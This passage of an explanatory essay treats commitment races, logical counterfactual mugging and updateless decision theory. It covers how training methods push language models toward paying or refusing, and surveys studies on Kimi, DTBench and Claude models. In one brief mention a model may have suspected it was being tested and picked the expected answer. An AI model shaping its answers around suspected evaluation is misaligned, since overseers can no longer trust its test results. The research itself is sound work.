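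One of Soto's two objections was that there is no sharp line between calculation and observation. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that no clear boundary separates truths of logic and meaning from truths about the world. The commenter answered that the line is clear for any particular agent, because observations arrive through its sensors and calculations are what it works out internally.

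This answer gives the agent a usable but somewhat arbitrary rule. An agent that read the 10,000th digit off a calculator would pay Omega, while one that worked it out itself would refuse. Soto was willing to set this objection aside and assume that all superintelligences would draw the line in the same place.

His more serious objection was that other agents might not follow the rule. An agent that always responds to what it calculates gets −1 in Chicken against anyone who has committed to daring. The commenter's rule also gives up the gains in Wei Dai's bargaining problem, where both sides would have welcomed a deal before they calculated the digit. Logical counterfactual mugging may be rare, but Soto expects the same difficulty in bargaining between agents that can predict each other.

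The rule would work better if all agents agreed not to exploit one another's calculations. Soto said he would follow such a norm if he were very sure that everyone else would. He thought it conceivable that superintelligences would converge on one, but doubted they would, because they might start with very different priors and make commitments before their beliefs converged. An agent can also gain by breaking the norm. If everyone calculates first and swerves, each gets −½, but a single agent that commits to daring gets 0.

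Another commenter suggested that agents could enforce a norm through punishment. Alice would first try to agree with Bob on a fair plan, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth −½ to each. If she found that he had committed to daring, she would dare too with a small probability, such as 6%. Bob would then expect −0.6 from bullying her, worse than the −½ from cooperating. Carrying out the punishment would leave Alice worse off, with an expected −1.54 instead of −1, but she wouldn't have to do it if the threat worked.

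This policy is the best answer to the temptation to commit first, and it lets Alice learn anything she likes about Bob. But it works only if Bob considers her policy before he commits and the two agree about what is fair. Soto pointed out that Bob might in turn punish Alice for demanding what she considers fair. The AIs that share the machine would do this, because each regards the other's idea of a fair demand as bullying.

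The commenter who wanted to update on calculations also suggested explicit precommitments when a case calls for them. An agent that hears about Omega's game before it calculates the digit can write a successor that pays, as in Slepnev's argument. This works well when the agent anticipates the problem, and it lets the agent think freely the rest of the time. Soto replied that the agent would still have to choose the precommitment before it had thought much about the situation, so it might choose badly. In Chicken, precommitting to dare also starts the race to commit first.

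*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent not simulate its opponent until it has made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the method might stop a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

Agents can also limit the damage through safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how they carry out a conflict that leave all of them better off. For example, Alice and Bob could agree that if both dare, they will stop short of the crash and take −2 each, provided that neither dares more often because of the agreement. Soto suggests that people could teach a young AI about such agreements before it makes a naive commitment. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to study how agents could lock themselves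 out of these agreements and how to prevent it.

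## What trained AI systems could approximate

Soto doubts that any real agent is completely updateless, because it would have to settle its whole future using one fixed set of beliefs. He thinks real agents are closer to the design he favours, slow-learning policy selection, in which a small agent that learns slowly sets policies for a more capable one. This resembles early policy selection. If the small agent recommends paying Omega, the capable agent will pay for a long time, even after it has calculated the digit. Eventually the small agent may learn enough to recommend refusing.

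Soto sees a partial version of this in people's desire for retribution. People often lose more by punishing a cheat than they recover, so someone who judged each case on its own would usually not punish. People who punish anyway are following a policy that is worthwhile because it deters cheating in other cases.

Current AI systems divide labour much as Soto's two agents do, though this comparison is an inference and not his own. Training adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Developers usually keep the weights fixed after that, while the model reasons about new problems. The weights therefore work as a policy that training selects before the model receives a particular offer or calculates a particular digit. A later training run can change the weights, much as Soto's small agent can change its recommendation.

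Training also compares policies without the prior over mathematics that UDT 1.1 needs, because it scores them by the rewards they get on practice problems. The mix of problems takes the place of the prior, as the sequence of problems did in Demski's averaging approach. Whether training leads to an updateless policy depends on how it assigns credit for rewards.

### Training on many logical muggings

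Suppose developers write a program that plays Omega and train a model on a long series of its offers. Each offer uses a new digit of pi, too far into the expansion for the model to calculate, and half the digits are even. If the digit is even, Omega asks the model for $10. If it is odd, Omega tells a copy of the model that the digit is even, asks the copy for $10, and gives the model $100 if the copy pays.

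Let p be the probability that the model pays when asked. On average, an offer then earns it:

½ × (−$10 × p) + ½ × ($100 × p) = $45p

Developers could train the model by scoring whole policies. They make several slightly different versions of the weights, run each through thousands of offers, and keep the version that earns the most. A version that pays 60% of the time earns about $27 an offer, and one that pays 40% of the time earns about $18. If they repeat this often enough, they should end up with a model that always pays.

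Language-model developers more often use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of individual actions. These methods make the model's actions in an episode (here, one offer) more likely if the reward was high and less likely if it was low. When the digit is even, paying loses $10 and refusing loses nothing, so training moves the model toward refusing. When the digit is odd, the model gets $100 or nothing without acting, so there is no action to make more or less likely.

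| What the method credits | Estimated gain from always paying instead of never paying | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Whole policies | ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45 | Pay |
| Only the model's own actions | ½ × (−$10) = −$5 | Refuse |
| The model's actions and the copy's | ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45 | Pay |

A model that starts by paying half the time averages $22.50 per offer. If training credits only its own actions, it learns to refuse, and its earnings fall to zero. The developers could see the drop, but the training method can't link the missing $100 prizes to the refusals that caused them.

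The developers can fix this because they wrote Omega. The copy's answer comes from an ordinary run of the model, so they can record it and treat it as one of the model's actions. They couldn't do this if the predictor belonged to somebody else. Scoring whole policies doesn't require this record, but measuring each version of the weights takes many offers.

The developers could also have the model make a binding choice of policy at the start of each episode, the same change that would make the bounded inductive agent pay. But the model may learn only to commit when offered that choice, and could still refuse if Omega asks for $10 without having offered it.

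Another option is to change who calculates the reward. *Approval-directed agency* (Oesterheld, 2019) studied agents that maximise a score from an overseer, and found that both the agent's own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score guide the agent. In the mugging, an overseer could score each answer by the policy's expected value before anyone knew the digit. Paying would then score 45 and refusing 0, so even a policy-gradient method would teach the model to pay.

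The result also depends on the digits. If more than ten in eleven are even, always paying loses money on average, and training that scores whole policies will produce a model that refuses. If the model can calculate the digits, it can do better by checking them and paying only when Omega's message is false, which earns $50 on average. Training would then produce a model that is good at recognising simulations, not an updateless one. The same could happen if digits repeated often enough for the model to memorise them.

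To prevent this, Omega could base its forecast on how often the model has paid when the digit really was even. There would then be no copy to credit, and the reward for each payment would come in later episodes. A score for the whole policy would still favour paying, provided it covered enough episodes.

### Experiments with agents that learn

The split between scoring actions and scoring policies agrees with earlier theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies problems whose rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. The agents in the paper are value-based, meaning they estimate the reward for each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate.

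In their version of Newcomb's problem, let q be the probability that the agent takes only the closed box. The rewards are:

Taking only the closed box: 10q

Taking both boxes: 5 + 10q

Average for the whole policy: q × 10q + (1 − q) × (5 + 10q) = 5 + 5q

The best policy is to take only the closed box every time, which earns 10. But whatever the policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only the closed one. Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available to an agent that follows that policy. They proved that if a value-based agent keeps exploring, learns accurate estimates and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. Here the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5.

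The same reasoning applies to the mugging. When Omega asks for money, refusing is worth $10 more than paying under every policy, so only refusing is ratifiable. The one exception is an agent that stops exploring. Bell and colleagues show that such an agent has to meet a weaker condition, which concerns only the actions it still takes. An agent that never tried refusing could therefore keep paying, but only because it had never found out what refusing earns.

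In the Death in Damascus problem, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will choose, and the best policy is to pick each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes the action it rates highest can't do this, so its policy never converges.

These problems can arise without a supernatural predictor. Bell and colleagues describe a trial in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers can't tell which style the car is using, so the trial makes careful driving look good. But if the company sells many careful cars, drivers will learn that the cars are timid and cut them off, slowing trips and removing some of the safety benefit. The company needed to know the effect of a careful policy, but the trial measured the effect of careful actions.

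Bell and colleagues point to other research in which the learner assigns values to whole policies and converges to the best one. They left policy-gradient methods to future work, so their theorems don't cover the method that learns to refuse in the training example.

A programmer could build a suitable Omega from the design in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The environment stores a copy of the agent, trains the copy on the same experience, and queries it about histories that didn't happen. In one environment, the copy receives the agent's real history with every reward changed to zero. For a mugging, the copy would receive a message that the digit is even. A policy-gradient agent in this environment should still learn to refuse to pay, unless the programmer also credited the agent for the copy's answers.

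In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that scores whole policies. They tested it on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the clear box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. If the predictor is right with probability α, always taking only the closed box earns 10α dollars on average, and always taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1. The two are equal when α is 0.55. The agent took only the closed box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, which is the best policy in each case. But they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test shows that it can calculate a good policy without showing whether it can learn one.

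*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the training example. The experiment applied a policy-gradient method to Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot. In one prompt, two stallholders at a fair each choose whether to hold or slash their price. The model is one stallholder, and the other is "another instance of this model with the same weights". Each gets one point if both hold and nothing if both slash. If only one slashes, that stallholder gets two points and the other loses one.

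Suppose the model and its copy each hold their price, and so cooperate, with probability p. Cooperating then earns 2p − 1 on average and defecting earns 2p, so defecting always looks one point better. But the policy as a whole earns p points, so a model that always cooperates gets one point and a model that always defects gets none. As in the mugging, the method counts the direct loss from the model's own action but ignores the matching change in its copy's action.

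The researchers trained Kimi on 32 prompts for 70 steps. At each step, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt, graded every answer by its average score against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, the cooperators average about −0.07 points and the defectors about 1.07. The group's average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely.

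The training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory in general. In 1,000 samples, it named CDT as the correct theory 3.4 times as often as before. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, it answered yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. This is good evidence that a policy-gradient method can push a model away from policies that would get it more reward. But the researchers chose a simple setting to make the effect easy to observe, and they expect weaker and noisier pressure in realistic training with many agents.

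### What language models say about Newcomb-like problems

Most tests of language models ask for an opinion, and the model neither gains nor loses anything by its answer. The main one is a dataset now called DTBench, which Oesterheld and colleagues released in 2024. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have a correct answer, such as questions about what CDT would recommend in a given case. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take one box or two.

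The 2024 study found that models that did better on the questions with correct answers also tended to agree more with EDT. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has since got 98% of those questions right, where random guessing would get 40%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, reproduces the trend toward EDT but also gives a reason to doubt that EDT best describes what the models favour. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory such as UDT would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer over CDT's. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10.

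One of those cases was a version of XOR blackmail in which a letter demands $100 million and the alternative is a scandal that costs $150 million. Mythos 5 refused to pay, as an updateless agent would. But it also recognised the problem from a paper on FDT and noted which answer was probably expected. Its choice may reflect what it had read, and Anthropic adds that the model may have suspected it was being tested.

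DTBench is a poor measure of updatelessness. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Anthropic model, members of the DTBench team explain that only a few of its questions, including counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail, distinguish updateless theories from EDT with updating. Of 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, only two were of this kind. The team tentatively plans to add questions that measure updatelessness separately.

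The Kimi researchers ran the 130 attitude questions before and after training. Between the two runs, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. Most of the questions don't separate EDT from updateless theories, so the shift could equally be a loss of support for either.

Informal tests show that a small change in the question can change models' answers. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports that every model tested in 2025 endorsed taking only the closed box. Pilot results suggested less support for cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma, although the two problems have nearly the same structure. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that all seven models given Newcomb's problem in early 2026 chose one box.

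That test then cut the prize in the closed box from $1,000,000 to $1,001, and two of the models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both boxes. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth about $991 and taking both is worth about $1,010, so switching is reasonable even for EDT. Grok, xAI's model, got roughly the same figures and still chose one box. These were single prompts, and the author found that small changes in wording altered how confident the models were.

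Models may also favour EDT in some answers because they understand CDT poorly. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, used a program to vary the themes and payoffs of Newcomb-like problems. Models scored 93.8% on questions about EDT and 48.7% on questions about CDT. This explanation is less convincing for Fable 5, which gets nearly all of DTBench's factual questions right.

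None of these studies reports what a model does when Omega's coin is a mathematical fact, and they provide more evidence about models' opinions than about their behaviour. In the Kimi experiment, where the model's choices affected its own training, those choices moved toward CDT, while the opinions of successive Claude models moved away from it. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning may favour CDT because training selects actions that cause high reward. Both trends could be real if Claude's training included few games against copies, or if what the models had read about decision theory mattered more.

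### Mathematics that a model works out while answering

A language model's weights don't change while it answers, but it can still learn mathematical facts along the way, because each piece of the answer becomes part of the input for the next. To find the middle digit of a long product, it can write out the multiplication, read off the digit, and use it in the rest of its reasoning. The same weights then determine how the model responds to a fact that wasn't available when it began answering.

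In terms of early policy selection, training corresponds to the first f(n) steps, and the written reasoning corresponds to the steps from f(n) to n. This is an inference, and the match is loose. A model with fixed weights can still change its answer once it has calculated the digit. Depending on what training rewarded, the weights can make it pay regardless of the digit, or refuse as soon as it finds an even one. Training can also leave some mathematics in the weights. A model that has read the opening digits of pi many times is like Appel's early self, which already knows that the third digit is 4.

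Anthropic's results show that reasoning can change a model's choices even when its weights stay the same. When the researchers had each model reason more before answering, the models understood the decision theories better and agreed with EDT more often. In a logical mugging, extra reasoning could make a model less likely to pay by giving it time to calculate the digit, after which paying looks like a pure loss. It could also make the model more likely to pay if the model works through the argument for paying. The DTBench results don't indicate which effect would be stronger.

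An experiment could separate the two. Omega's coin could be the parity of the middle digit of the product of two new ten-digit numbers, which the model can't have memorised but can calculate. Researchers would ask the same model for the $10 in two conditions, one where it has just worked out the digit and one where it has thought about the offer for just as long without doing the multiplication. A model that is updateless about its own calculations should pay equally often in both. To measure behaviour and not just opinion, the experiment would have to deduct the payment from a score the model was really trying to maximise.
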